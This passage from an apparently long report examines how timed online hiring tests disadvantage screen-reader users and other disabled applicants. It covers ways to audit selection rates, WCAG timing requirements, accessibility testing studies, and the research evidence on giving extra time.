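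Applicants have some reason to worry about where their answers go. In the same paper, five language models were asked to choose between three candidates whose profiles differed only in their answer to the disability question. With every model and for all 16 occupations, the candidate who declared no disability did better than the others, including the one who declined to answer. These models were small or are now old, and the finding matters only if the selection system receives the answers. An employer can keep the answers out of that system, but applicants cannot easily check that it has.

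Privacy law restricts the use of disability data but does not rule out monitoring. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, explain that British and EU law treats information about disability as "special category" data, which an organisation needs a specific legal ground to use. An applicant's consent is often not enough, because people may not feel free to refuse a prospective employer. But British law also has a ground for monitoring equality of opportunity, which can allow an employer to check whether a system treats disabled applicants worse, though not to use the same data in a decision about a particular applicant.

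An independent body could collect the answers instead and give the employer only totals. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement. The Dutch student finance agency had used a simple scoring rule to decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from their parents. At the agency's request, the national statistics office supplied totals on the students' migration backgrounds without identifying anyone. These totals helped reveal indirect discrimination against students with non-European backgrounds. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

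The statistics office protected privacy by rounding its figures to the nearest ten and withholding results for groups of fewer than ten people. Under the same policy, an employer with five applicants who use assistive technology would see no results for them. It would need about 2,000 applicants to expect ten who do, the minimum for reporting.

Applicants would also have to trust the independent body. Trewin reports that ACT, an American testing organisation, had given colleges disability information about their applicants and sold it to third parties, and that students were suing over it. Keeping the data from the employer helps only if whoever holds it must follow strict rules.

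Employers and test companies already record who asked for an accommodation, but these requests are a poor measure of who needed one. If two of the five users ask for extra time and pass, while the other three don't ask and fail, the records show a 100% pass rate for people with accommodations. That rate describes only the test with extra time and leaves out everyone who took the standard version. The analysis of 400,000 people in the previous section had the same limitation.

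Some applicants do not request an accommodation because they do not realise they need one. Lundgard argues that opaque hiring systems make it hard to request an accommodation or challenge a result, since job seekers may not notice when or how the system puts them at a disadvantage. The number of requests may therefore be better evidence of exclusion than the requesters' results. If several thousand people take a timed test and nobody asks for extra time, the most likely explanation is that the option is hard to find or that people are afraid to use it.

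### Pooling records across employers

Several employers could combine their records to get a larger sample. At a rate of five users per thousand, thirty employers with 1,000 applicants each would together have about 150 users, just enough for the 2% shortlist. A company that sells the same test to many employers could get a large sample more easily. Criteria Corp reports ten million test-takers for its aptitude test, which would include about 50,000 users at the same rate, but the company would need to know who they were.

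Pooling data across employers can create a gap that no individual employer has. Suppose one employer passes half its applicants and another passes a tenth, and each receives 5,000 applications from people who do not use assistive technology. The lenient employer also has 20 applicants who use it, and the strict one has 80. Each employer passes both groups at the same rate, so 10 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 pass. In the combined data, 18% of assistive technology users pass compared with 30% of other applicants, an impact ratio of 0.6.

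An auditor can solve this by calculating how many users would pass at each employer's usual rate and adding the results. Here the expected total is 10 + 8 = 18, the same as the number who passed.

Raghavan and colleagues explain that pooling data across employers makes estimates less erratic but can move them away from the conditions at any one company. If one employer puts the test inside an inaccessible recruitment website and another uses a version that works well, the average could look tolerable even though the first employer excludes every screen-reader user. Pooling works best when the employers use the same test, on the same pages and with the same time limit.

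### Predicting who is disabled

An auditor could also try to infer disability from the data. Test software may log key presses and mouse movements as well as completion time, and someone who presses Tab constantly and never moves a mouse may well be using a screen reader. The auditor would train a model on people whose use of assistive technology is known, apply it to everyone else, and compare the selection rates of predicted users and non-users.

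Because users of assistive technology are rare, even an accurate model would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose that 1,000 applicants include five users, and that the model detects 90% of users and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average it flags 4.5 users and about 20 others, so fewer than one in five of the people it flags use assistive technology.

This almost hides the exclusion. If all the users fail and half of all other applicants pass, about 41% of the flagged group passes, compared with 50% of unflagged applicants. The impact ratio is 0.82, so the test meets the four-fifths rule even though every user failed.

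The auditor could try to correct for the model's mistakes, but would have to guess how many of the 20 wrongly flagged people passed. If half of them passed, none of the users did. If 45% of them passed, about one user did, which is a selection rate of 22%. A small error in the guess therefore changes the conclusion from total exclusion to something much milder.

The error can also make the test look worse for disabled applicants than it is. If the model uses completion time to predict disability, it will wrongly flag people who were slow because they found the questions hard, and these people tend to get low scores. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives the general rule that a proxy with a weak or incorrect link to the real characteristic can make bias look either smaller or larger.

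The loss of privacy is considerable. The employer would hold a list of people it suspects of being disabled, including some who had chosen not to disclose a disability and many who are not disabled. Binns and Kirkham explain that data can count as special category data if they reveal a disability, even when no field records it. They also cite a warning by Trewin and others that treating people differently because an AI system has inferred a disability is an "ethical minefield".

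An independent body could reduce the risk by making the predictions itself, reporting only totals and deleting the rest. But for a single employer with a handful of users, the estimate would be too unreliable to justify even this arrangement. Asking applicants about assistive technology after the test, and keeping their answers from recruiters, would be less intrusive and would probably give the employer more information.

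### Finding disadvantaged groups without labels

Some auditing methods look for any group that does badly, without trying to identify disabled people, and a person then works out who is in the group. Holstege and colleagues tested one such method on the Dutch student data. The software starts with everyone in a single group, finds the group in which outcomes vary most, splits it in two, and repeats until further splits would make the groups too small. The researchers held back a fifth of the data to check that the differences the software found were not flukes.

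The method divided 214,599 students into three groups. The scoring rule had labelled 50% of the first group as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% of the other two. The method used no data on migration background, but figures from the statistics office suggested that 41% of the first group had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% of the others. The method found much of the same pattern as the original audit, which had used demographic data.

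This is impressive, but the method needs large groups. The smallest minimum group size the researchers tried was 5,000 people, and an employer would need a million applicants to have 5,000 who use assistive technology. A smaller minimum would make chance findings more likely.

The software can also group people only by information in the data. Given timed-test records, it would probably show that slow applicants fail more often, which an employer that scores speed already knows. The researchers needed outside figures to connect their high-risk group with migration background, and an employer is unlikely to find comparable figures on screen-reader use. Holstege and colleagues say the tool cannot establish discrimination without human judgement.

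An employer can learn more by examining its slowest applicants directly. Their overall pass rate is not much help, because they will do worse on any test that rewards speed. Completion time may not distinguish among them either. Under a 30-minute limit, everyone who runs out of time has a completion time of 30 minutes, whether they had one question left or twenty.

It is more useful to count applicants who answered accurately but did not finish, like the screen-reader user who reached 22 of 40 questions and got 80% of them right. The employer does not need to know whether they are disabled. If there are many, the time limit is screening out capable applicants, and the employer has a reason to reconsider it whatever caused the delay.

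Response times on individual questions can help explain why an applicant was slow. Suppose a typical applicant spends 20 seconds on an easy question and 60 on a hard one. One slow applicant takes 30 and 130 seconds, and another takes 60 and 100. If the test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, both average 80 seconds per question, but the first loses most time on the hard questions, while the second loses 40 seconds on every question. A page that is awkward to use might cause that steady delay, but so could a poor internet connection.

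The test may still exclude disabled applicants even if the records show no one who answered accurately but did not finish. Someone who cannot read a chart may guess wrong, and someone who cannot reach the answer buttons may give up before getting a score. In the records, they look like people who lacked the ability or lost interest, and the employer can tell the difference only by having people who use assistive technology try the test.

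## Testing the assessment itself

An employer or test publisher can check for these problems before any applicant takes the test. This requires data from far fewer disabled people than comparing selection rates does, and nobody has to miss out on a job to provide it.

### Measuring speededness

One way to start is to run the test on a trial group and look at the questions people did not get to. Psychologists calculate a speed quotient for each question:

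speed quotient = U / (U + W)

U is the number of people who never reached the question, and W is the number who reached it but skipped it or got it wrong. The quotient is the share of missed marks that comes from running out of time. Furlano and colleagues found that it never exceeded 0.23 on the Canadian military test described earlier, below their warning level of 0.30.

That test has three parts: 15 verbal questions in 5 minutes, 15 spatial questions in 10 minutes and 30 problem-solving questions in 30 minutes. The researchers counted every question after the last one a person answered as unreached, and any earlier blank as skipped. The quotients rose towards the end of each part but stayed low. The researchers also checked whether a statistical model explained the scores better when it included speed. It did not, so they concluded that speed was not a factor in the test. The second check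 was fairly weak, because the model let speed affect only the last question in each part.

A low quotient for all applicants can hide a few people who never finish. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and five of them use assistive technology. Of the other 995, 700 answer the last question correctly, 245 miss it and 50 never reach it, which gives a quotient of 50/295, or 0.17. If none of the five reaches the question, the quotient is 55/300, or 0.18, for the whole group and 1 for the five alone. A publisher should therefore recruit users of assistive technology for the trial and calculate their quotients separately.

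The quotient also depends on how hard the question is. If 100 of 1,000 people never reach a question and 90% of the rest answer it correctly, the quotient is 0.53. If only 30% of the rest answer correctly, it is 0.14, although equally many people ran out of time. Power tests tend to put harder questions later, so the quotient may be least sensitive for the questions that people are most likely to run out of time to answer.

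Guessing also hides the problem. Someone who picks random answers to the last eight questions in the final minute has "reached" all of them, and the wrong guesses count towards W. Response times of a second or two would reveal the guessing. Extra time may therefore still make a difference when the quotient is low, as the later experiments with the Canadian test showed.

A more direct method is for the publisher to let the trial group work without a time limit and apply one afterwards. *How much power and speed is measured in this test?* (2013) describes a version that applies cut-offs to recorded response times. The publisher could calculate what each person would have scored after 20, 30 or 45 minutes, and see who loses marks as the limit gets shorter. The results would only approximate a real timed test, because people hurry when they know about a limit.

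### Time limits in the accessibility guidelines

The main international standard for accessible web pages is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its testable requirements have three levels, from A (the most basic) to AAA (the strictest).

W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* explains the basic requirement for time limits. A page that sets a limit must offer at least one of these options:

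- The user can turn the limit off beforehand.
- The user can adjust it beforehand, to at least ten times the default.
- The page warns the user before time runs out and allows at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar. The user can do this at least ten times.

W3C's guidelines exempt time limits longer than 20 hours, limits for real-time events such as auctions, and "essential" limits, where an extension would invalidate the activity. A timed test can therefore conform to the guidelines even if a blind applicant cannot extend the limit. For such cases, W3C suggests that a third party control the time, for example by "granting double time on a test".

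It is less clear which tests qualify for the exception. Under W3C's definition, a time limit is essential if removing it would fundamentally change the content or what it does, and no conforming alternative would achieve the same thing. A typing-speed test clearly qualifies. An employer that times a reasoning test only to prevent cheating has a weaker case, because it could supervise applicants instead. But W3C's *No time limits*, an unpublished draft for the next version of the guidelines, gives a "timed exam" as an example of an essential limit, whatever the exam measures. The test publisher Pearson repeats the exception in its guidance, *Timing Adjustable*, but advises designers to avoid time limits where they can.

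A time limit that is essential to the test does not automatically justify a session timeout. W3C holds organisations responsible for limits set by their web servers. It suggests that sites ask inactive users whether they are still there and, if they respond, let them continue exactly where they left off. This would help prevent a recruitment system from recording a slow applicant as withdrawn.

The strictest level, AAA, has no exception for essential time limits. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.3 No Timing (Level AAA)* gives the example of an online test that its designers calibrated on the scores of people who had no time limit.

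The next version, WCAG 3.0, may require less at the basic level. Its September 2026 draft (W3C, 2026) lists adjustable timeouts as a "supplemental" requirement, and a page needs to meet only the "core" requirements to conform. The draft may well change, since W3C expects the work to take a few more years (*WCAG 3 Introduction*).

### What automated checkers miss

Developers often check pages with software that scans the code for faults such as an image with no description. These checkers are quick and cheap, but *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that widely used ones together cover only a sixth of the WCAG requirements. Thomas Fischer, who led that research, recommends using several tools in parallel (University of Skövde, *Hundreds of thousands are excluded from public authorities websites*).

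Even when combined, accessibility checkers can miss most errors. Zhong and colleagues ran 11 checkers on 682 small test cases covering ten requirements that often need hands-on testing, such as whether every control works from the keyboard. The best combination of rules from all 11 found 33.5% of the errors, and 30.3% of the errors it reported were false alarms. The cases were deliberately difficult, so results on ordinary pages may differ.

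Many faults appear only when someone uses the page. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dialog box that opens with correct labels while the keyboard focus, where key presses take effect, stays on the page behind it. In a hiring test, the box might be a warning that five minutes remain. An applicant using a screen reader could lose some of those minutes trying to find and close it.

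Ge and colleagues built a checker that presses keys at random and tests rules such as "when a dialog opens, the focus must move inside it". It reported 309 faults on 31 websites made for the study, of which 274 were real. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent operate web pages. On 197 elements from 54 real pages, their system found 79% of the errors, and 93% of its reports were correct, but it found only about half of the keyboard and focus errors. They used saved copies of the pages, so the study does not show how well the system would work on a live test behind a login.

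A page can also pass every check and still be slow to use. Power, Freire and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, watched 32 blind people attempt tasks on 16 websites. The participants ran into problems 1,383 times, and the guidelines of the time covered only 50.4% of these. One site met the strictest level, AAA, but its testers reported 51 problems and rated 18 of them major or catastrophic. W3C has updated the guidelines, but they still set no maximum number of steps for a task.

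Completion time depends heavily on the number of actions a task takes. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026), blind users averaged 9.72 actions each time they navigated to something, compared with 1.30 for sighted users. The two groups needed similar numbers of actions for typing and selecting.

Suppose an applicant navigates twice per question, once to the answers and once to the "next" button. At the pace Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded, this would take a screen-reader user about 23 seconds per question and a sighted person 3 seconds. Over 40 questions the difference is about 13 minutes, even if the page breaks no rule. The WCAG 3.0 draft does let organisations voluntarily state that they have reviewed their pages to keep keyboard effort close to that of other input methods.

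### Trying the page with several screen readers

A study of online job applications shows that testing with one screen reader is not enough. In *Online Job Applications Still Need Improvements*, an article for the American Foundation for the Blind, McDonnall describes how three experienced, totally blind testers tried to apply to 30 Fortune 500 companies in 2021. One used NVDA with Chrome, one used JAWS with Chrome, and one used VoiceOver with Safari on a Mac. An accessibility engineer watched all 90 sessions and helped the testers get past any fault that would have stopped them.

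The testers found 694 faults, 73 of which were critical, meaning that the tester could not have continued alone. They could have completed 50 of the 90 attempts without help. Of the 30 applications, 26 worked for at least one tester but only 7 worked for all three, so 29 of the 50 successes were on applications that failed for another tester. A company that tested its form with one screen reader and found no critical fault would have been wrong more than half the time to assume that the form worked with all three.

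Each tester used a different combination of software, so some of the variation may come from the testers rather than the software. An employer could separate the two by having several people use each screen reader.

Completing an application took 46 minutes on average, with times ranging from 20 minutes to 2 hours and 15 minutes. The study had no sighted testers for comparison, so it cannot show how much of this time was due to blindness and how much to faults in the page. On 40% of the applications, at least two testers noticed features added specifically for screen readers, such as hidden instructions, and about a third of these attempts to help made the experience worse.

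The 56% success rate was about double the 28% in a 2011 study, although the methods differed. These were application forms, which people can usually complete at their own pace. A fault that takes up ten minutes is annoying on a form but could decide the result of a 30-minute test.

### Timing people on two versions of the test

A publisher can run a controlled trial to measure how much time the test page adds for users of assistive technology. It recruits these users and other people with similar knowledge of the subject, using a spoken test with no time limit to match them. Matching them on online test scores would undermine the comparison, because the page may have affected those scores.

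Developers then build an accessible version of the test and an inaccessible one, for example with unlabelled charts and answer boxes that need a mouse. Everyone takes both versions on their own computer, without a time limit. Each person gets a different but equally difficult set of questions the second time, and the publisher varies which set and which version come first. The results might look like this:

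| Average time per question | Accessible version | Inaccessible version | Cost of the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of assistive technology | 75 seconds | 120 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Other participants | 45 seconds | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Gap between the groups | 30 seconds | 70 seconds | 40 seconds |

Faults in the page slowed users of assistive technology by 45 seconds a question. Ability cannot explain this, because the same people took both versions. The faults also slowed other participants by 5 seconds, so the extra delay for users of assistive technology is 40 seconds.

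The 30-second gap on the accessible version would remain even if the page were repaired. It comes mostly from operating the assistive technology, though it may also include differences in knowledge that the matching missed. The 70-second gap on the inaccessible version also includes delays caused by the page's defects, and an employer that already uses such a test would see only this combined gap in its records. Over 40 questions, repairing the page would save users of assistive technology 30 minutes, but they would still need 50 minutes, while others need 30.

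The Disability Rights Commission made a similar comparison in 2004, but its accessible and inaccessible pages belonged to different websites, so some of the difference in results may have come from the tasks rather than the pages' accessibility. Using equally difficult questions in both versions of the assessment avoids this problem.

The publisher could add a few questions that need no thought, such as "select the third answer". The time people spend on these is a rough measure of how long the page takes to operate.

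A trial of the assessment should also record who gives up, because someone who abandons a question after 20 seconds looks fast. The phone study in *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* included the times of unsuccessful attempts. That was reasonable because people completed about as many tasks with either screen reader, but an inaccessible assessment might make many more people give up.

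A trial like this can be small. If the faults add 45 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds between people, about 16 users of assistive technology would give an 80% chance of detecting the delay, far fewer than the 1,000 or so needed to detect a halved selection rate in applicant records. But 16 people cannot represent every disability, and the average delay for screen-reader users is a poor guide to the delay for someone who uses a switch. Volunteers may also be more confident with computers than applicants are.

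### Finding questions that are harder for one group

A few questions may cause most of a test's problems. Psychologists look for these questions by checking for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for one group than for other people of equal ability. Comparing the groups' overall success rates on a question would not show this, because one group might know less about the subject.

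The usual approach is to sort people into bands by their test scores and compare the groups within each band. Suppose that one question produces these results:

| Score band | Other applicants: right / wrong | Screen-reader users: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 200 / 200 | 10 / 30 |
| Higher | 320 / 80 | 20 / 20 |

A common summary is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) ÷ Σ(B × C / N)

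In each band, A and B are the numbers of other applicants who got the question right and wrong, C and D are the same numbers for screen-reader users, and N is everyone in the band. Σ means adding up the bands. A ratio of 1 means the question is equally hard for both groups. Here the ratio is about 3.4, so the odds of a right answer are more than three times as high for other applicants as for screen-reader users with similar scores. If the question relies on a chart with no description, the missing description is the likely cause.

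The method works only if the total score is a fair measure of ability. If a poorly designed page makes all 40 questions harder by the same amount for screen-reader users, their totals fall and the analysis compares them with people of lower ability. No single question then stands out, although the whole test is unfair to screen-reader users. A timing trial would reveal this.

Time limits can also distort the analysis. If slower applicants do not reach the last five questions and the analyst counts these as wrong, the questions will look harder for those applicants even if the content is fine. The analyst should treat unreached questions separately from wrong answers.

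Sample size is another obstacle, because reliable results often require about 200 people in each group. If five in every thousand applicants use a screen reader, a group of 200 requires about 40,000 applicants, so the method suits a large test publisher better than a single employer.

### Predicting times from keystrokes

Designers can estimate completion times before anyone tries the page. A keystroke-level model breaks a practised task into small steps, such as pressing a key or pausing to think, gives each a standard time and adds them up. For someone using a screen reader, the model also has to include listening time.

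Suppose a screen reader user has to press Tab 25 times to get past the logo, menu and countdown before each question. If each press takes 0.2 seconds and is followed by two spoken words, which take 0.4 seconds at 300 words a minute, this adds 15 seconds per question, or ten minutes over 40 questions. A heading that the user could jump to with one key would save nearly all of this time.

Such estimates can be far off. *Towards a Tool for Keystroke Level Modeling of Skilled Screen Reading* (Trewin, John and colleagues, 2010) compared a model's predicted time with the time an expert took to look up financial data using the JAWS screen reader. The model predicted 91.9 seconds, but the expert took 48.7.

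The modelling software came from research on visual interfaces and treated listening, thinking and acting as consecutive steps. The expert did all three at once, listening at about 900 words a minute and often pressing the next key after only a few syllables. The software also inserted pauses for thought before key presses that had become automatic, but removing those pauses lowered the prediction only to 83.7 seconds.

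This was one exceptionally fast person on a familiar task. Applicants taking an unfamiliar test will probably be slower, and the model leaves out time spent recovering from faults, so an employer should not use its predictions to set a time limit. The predictions are more useful for choosing between two layouts, because an error that affects both equally does not change their order.

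## Extra time, untimed tests and accessible design

An employer whose test disadvantages users of assistive technology can give extra time to applicants who ask, set a limit so generous that hardly anyone runs out of time, or redesign the test so that it takes less time to operate. Employers can combine these changes, but most rely on extra time, which is also the change that researchers have studied most.

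### What extra time does to a score

The slower applicant in the earlier 40-question example uses a screen reader, takes 80 seconds per question and gets 80% of answers right. The test has a 30-minute limit and a pass mark of 24. The table shows how this applicant would do with more time, leaving out guesses at unreached questions.

| Extra time | Limit | Questions reached | Average score | Chance of passing |
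|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 22 | 17.6 | 0% |
| 25% | 37.5 minutes | 28 | 22.4 | 31% |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 33 | 26.4 | 89% |
| 100% | 60 minutes | 40 | 32 | Over 99% |

The equally accurate applicant who takes 40 seconds per question also averages 32 and almost never fails. With 25% extra time, the screen-reader user would still fail about two times in three, yet 25% was the only adjustment on one of the two platforms that Luria and colleagues used. An employer that offered it could truthfully say it had accommodated the screen-reader user, who would probably still be rejected.

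### How much extra time people need

The most useful figures from hiring are about 40 years old. They come from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which worked out time limits for visually impaired applicants taking its exam for federal professional and administrative jobs. *Employment Testing of Persons with Disabling Conditions* (Daley, Dollard and colleagues, 1988) gives the results as multiples of the standard time.

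| Format | Short passage with five answer choices | Questions with a lot of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Large print | 1.7 to 2.4 | 5 |
| Audiotape | 2.0 to 2.9 | 7 |
| Human reader | 2.4 to 2.6 | 7 |
| Braille | 2.1 to 3.3 | 7 |

The figures are ranges because the exam had three parts with short passages, each needing a different amount of time. *Pre-Employment Testing and the ADA* (1997), a Cornell University guide for employers, summarises the finding as at least double time in every format, which is roughly right, though large print sometimes needed a little less. The figures are also close to the ratios for blind students taking the SAT.

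The multiples for computation are probably too high, because that part of the exam was too short for many other applicants as well. Applicants also had to work without a calculator. Pennsylvania's civil service commission used to ban talking calculators and sometimes gave blind candidates extra time to do the sums in their heads. Its staff later judged this particularly unfair, because other candidates did not have to do mental arithmetic. Allowing a talking calculator would have been a better accommodation than five or seven times the standard time.

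None of these people used a screen reader on a web page, so an employer should not copy the numbers. Professional testing standards published in 1985 advised test publishers to base extended time limits on measurements where possible, rather than multiply the standard time. They also warned about fatigue. Most people can manage a 30-minute test extended to an hour, but doubling the time for a two-hour set of tests makes it four hours long.

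Publishers and exam boards tend to use round numbers. Predictive Index's guidance for employers, *Cognitive Assessment accommodations*, offers 18-minute and 24-minute versions of its 12-minute test. Schools in England usually give 25% extra time, while 50% is more common in the United States. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), a review for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, found no empirical basis for choosing 25% over any other amount. It mentions a suggestion that 25% was simply convenient to administer.

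One study in Cuff and colleagues' review did support 25% extra time, but it concerned university students with learning disabilities taking a reading test. The reviewers doubt that anyone could calculate the right amount for each person on each test, because it also depends on things like knowledge, anxiety and stamina. Some people will therefore get too little time and others too much.

### Whether extra time is fair

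Applicants with extra time compete for the same interviews as applicants without it. OPM's *What is an assessment accommodation* says an accommodation should provide equal access without giving an unfair advantage. Researchers test whether extra time does this by giving it to people with and without disabilities and comparing how much each group's scores rise.

Two hypotheses describe what they might find. Let G_D be the average gain for disabled people and G_N the average gain for everyone else:

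- maximum potential: G_D > 0 and G_N = 0
- differential boost: G_D > G_N > 0

According to the maximum-potential hypothesis, people without disabilities already do as well as they can in the standard time, so extra time helps only the people it is meant for. If this is true, there is little reason to dispute giving them extra time.

Under the differential-boost hypothesis, extra time helps everyone but helps disabled people more. Suppose it raises disabled applicants' average from 22 to 28, and would raise everyone else's from 28 to 30. If only disabled applicants receive it, both groups average 28, but the other applicants can complain that this is unfair because they would also have scored higher with more time. Furlano and colleagues cite two specialists, Lovett and Lewandowski, who for this reason reject differential boost as a justification for extra time.

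Sireci and colleagues, quoted in *Do Accommodated GMAT Test Takers Have an Unfair Advantage?* (Johnson, Rudner and Sibert, 2008), reply that if everyone gains from an accommodation, the test conditions could be "too stringent for all students". In that case, the employer should relax the time limit rather than refuse the accommodation.

Cuff and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, and most found that extra time helped at least some people. Disabled students often gained more than others. In some studies everyone gained about equally, in a few, only disabled students gained, and occasionally nobody did.

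Much of this variation seems to come from the time limits. When most people could finish in the standard time, extra time made little difference. Some researchers set limits so tight that time pressure remained even with extra time, and in those studies students without disabilities sometimes gained more than students with disabilities. Extra time cannot replace missing knowledge. In one study, pupils with learning disabilities gained less than their classmates on computation but more on problem-solving, which involved more reading and writing.

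The two experiments by Furlano and colleagues are especially relevant because they used a test designed to select recruits. Participants took a practice version of the Canadian military's 60-question aptitude test with 50% more time than usual.

| | Military trainees | University students |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 122 | 234 |
| With a learning disability or ADHD | 24 | 27 |
| Format | Paper | Computer |
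| Average score in the standard time | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Average score with 50% more time | 39.4 | 37.7 |

The trainees wrote in blue until the standard time ran out and then in red, so the researchers could tell which answers were written in the extra time. In both experiments, most of the gain was on the problem-solving part. The students' scores rose even with 12.5% more time. The gains of people with and without learning disabilities or ADHD showed no statistically significant difference in either experiment. Furlano and colleagues concluded that extra time is not an appropriate accommodation on this test if only some people receive it.

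The experiments show that the standard limit lowers many people's marks, but they are weaker evidence about who deserves extra time. The disability groups were small, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference in gains. The students also seem to have worked to the longer limit from the start, which may have slowed their pace and exaggerated their gain.

The trainees with learning disabilities or ADHD did not run out of time more than the others. In the standard time, they attempted 56.9 questions on average, compared with 57.2 for the others, so there was little difference in speed for extra time to correct.

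Results from a real admissions test, the GMAT for business schools, look more favourable. Johnson and colleagues examined the records of more than a million people who took the test between 2001 and 2006. They matched 2,305 people who had received accommodations with others of similar age, sex, university grades and plans. The two groups' average total scores were almost identical, at 546.1 and 544.8. In 2005, the one year with detailed records, about 96% of people with accommodations received extra time.

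Without matching, people with accommodations would have shown a 20-point advantage over all other test-takers, partly because they were more likely to be US citizens. But the similar scores after matching do not prove that everyone got the right amount of time. Some people may have had too much and others too little, and nobody knows what they would have scored under the standard limit.

### How far the evidence applies to screen-reader users

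Most research on extra time concerns learning disabilities and ADHD, and Cuff and colleagues call for more work on other disabilities. The findings do not fully apply to people who use assistive technology, because these people lose time for a different reason.

A learning disability can slow reading or calculation, which may be part of what the test is meant to measure. Critics can therefore argue that extra time changes what the score means. A screen-reader user, by contrast, loses much of the time listening to controls and moving around the page, which no employer sets out to test. Extra time for these tasks doesn't make the questions easier.

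College grades give some support for treating the groups separately. In research that Daley and colleagues describe, SAT scores obtained under special conditions generally predicted the first-year grades of students with visual or physical disabilities about as well as ordinary scores did for other students. Students with learning disabilities got lower grades than their scores predicted, especially those who had taken the most time.

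Daley and colleagues saw this as a possible sign that some students with learning disabilities had received too much time. It could also mean that colleges gave these students less help in exams than they had received on the SAT. Neither explanation is a reason to suspect that blind applicants get an undue advantage.

The amounts of extra time also differ. About half of the studies that Cuff and colleagues reviewed gave people around 50% or 100% more time, so an employer might reasonably choose 50%. The OPM figures suggest that 50% would be too little for most visually impaired applicants.

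One finding probably does carry over: the effect of extra time depends on how tight the limit is. The faster applicant in the 40-question example finishes in under 27 minutes, so doubling the limit would only give that applicant more time to check answers. Fewer than 1% of applicants finish the Criteria Cognitive Aptitude Test, so almost anyone taking it could use extra time to answer more questions.

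The exact amount of extra time therefore matters much more when the time limit is tight. Suppose a screen-reader user needs 1.8 times as long as other people and receives double time. If everyone else can finish comfortably, the surplus is harmless. On a very tight test, it gives the user the equivalent of about 11% more working time than other applicants get, and the Canadian students gained marks from an increase of about that size.

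### Limits that nearly everyone can meet

Daley and colleagues propose setting a time limit that 90% or 95% of applicants can meet and giving unlimited time to disabled applicants who need it. Unlimited time would give them little advantage, because almost everyone else would have finished within the limit. The employer would no longer have to decide whether someone needs 50% or 80% more time. *Pre-Employment Testing and the ADA* calls this the ideal solution and suggests a 95% completion rate.

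A small increase in the time limit can be enough for nearly all applicants to finish. Suppose that applicants' average time per question on the 40-question test follows a bell curve, with a mean of 40 seconds and a standard deviation of 8 seconds. About 73% of them would finish within 30 minutes. To let 95% finish, the employer would have to extend the limit to just over 35 minutes.

The slower applicant still needs 53 minutes, so the new limit is not enough without the offer of unlimited time. Even when 95% of applicants finish, the remaining 5% can easily include every screen-reader user, as the opening section explained. An employer could go further and let anyone continue past the limit, which would also help disabled people who had not asked for an accommodation.

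A tightly timed test would need a bigger change. Applicants to the Criteria test have 18 seconds per question, so letting nearly everyone finish would mean a much longer test or far fewer questions. Shorter tests are less reliable, which means that a person's score depends more on luck. A standard formula, named after the psychologists Spearman and Brown, estimates by how much:

new reliability = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

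Here r is the present reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is the new length divided by the old. Halving the Canadian military test to 30 questions (k = 0.5) would lower its reliability from 0.90 to about 0.82. That is a real loss, but many employers could accept it, and it would be smaller if they cut mainly questions that most applicants never reach.

Security is a harder problem, because some employers rely on time limits to prevent cheating. They could instead supervise the test, draw the questions at random from a large bank, or ask shortlisted applicants a few similar questions at interview. Each of these takes money or staff time. But short limits are poor protection against an applicant who shows the question to an AI model, which can answer in seconds.

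The US federal government, a very large employer, already allows flexible timing on some hiring tests. Applicants for many federal jobs take online tests called USA Hire. According to OPM's *How to request a reasonable accommodation*, people who take these tests unsupervised can stop after any question and resume later, as long as they finish by the deadline. They do not have to request this, but the instructions for a particular test may rule it out.

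The employer would also lose some information about speed, though this may not matter much on a reasoning test. Furlano and colleagues compared scores on the Canadian test with scores on a separate test of cognitive ability. With extra time, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.57 among the trainees and from 0.53 to 0.60 among the students. The test therefore measured ability at least as well with extra time, but the researchers did not check whether it predicted job performance equally well.

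If a job requires speed, the employer can measure it in a separate short test. Extra time makes no sense there, because the test measures speed. *Pre-Employment Testing and the ADA* advises employers to decide whether the job needs that kind of speed and, if not, to drop or replace the test.

### Why some people do not ask for accommodations

Extra time on request helps only people who ask for it, and they usually have to ask before they have seen the test. An applicant has to learn that there is a timed test, realise that the page will be slow, find out whom to ask, disclose a disability and wait for an answer.

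Many people fail at the first of these steps. Most participants in the study by Luria and colleagues saw no options for accommodations or assumed there were none. Those who looked for information on how to request one found none. Predictive Index acknowledges that many test-takers do not know they can ask. It advises employers to tell every applicant about the timed test beforehand and to invite requests even from people who are unsure, which takes almost no effort.

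Requesting an accommodation can take a lot of work, as it does for the USA Hire tests. OPM's *How do I request a reasonable accommodation for the assessment process?* tells applicants to answer "Yes" to a question in the job application or contact a help desk. They must then send documents from a medical professional that explain the disability, how it affects the test and how the accommodation would help. They must not open the test until OPM has decided, and they then have at least 48 hours to complete it.

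OPM's *Standards applied in the accommodation process* requires an applicant who starts a test without an accommodation to finish it without one. They cannot retake it with an accommodation until the normal waiting period for a retest has passed. A screen-reader user who finds on the third question that each answer takes two minutes to enter must therefore complete the test under those conditions. This rule stops people from previewing the questions, but OPM could do that by giving them different questions on the retest.

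OPM encourages applicants who are unsure to try a practice test first. This is good advice as long as the practice test works like the real one. SHL is more flexible about late requests. In *Reasonable Accommodations*, its guidance for US employers, it tells them to make an adjustment even if the need only becomes clear during the process, and not to hold the late change against the applicant.

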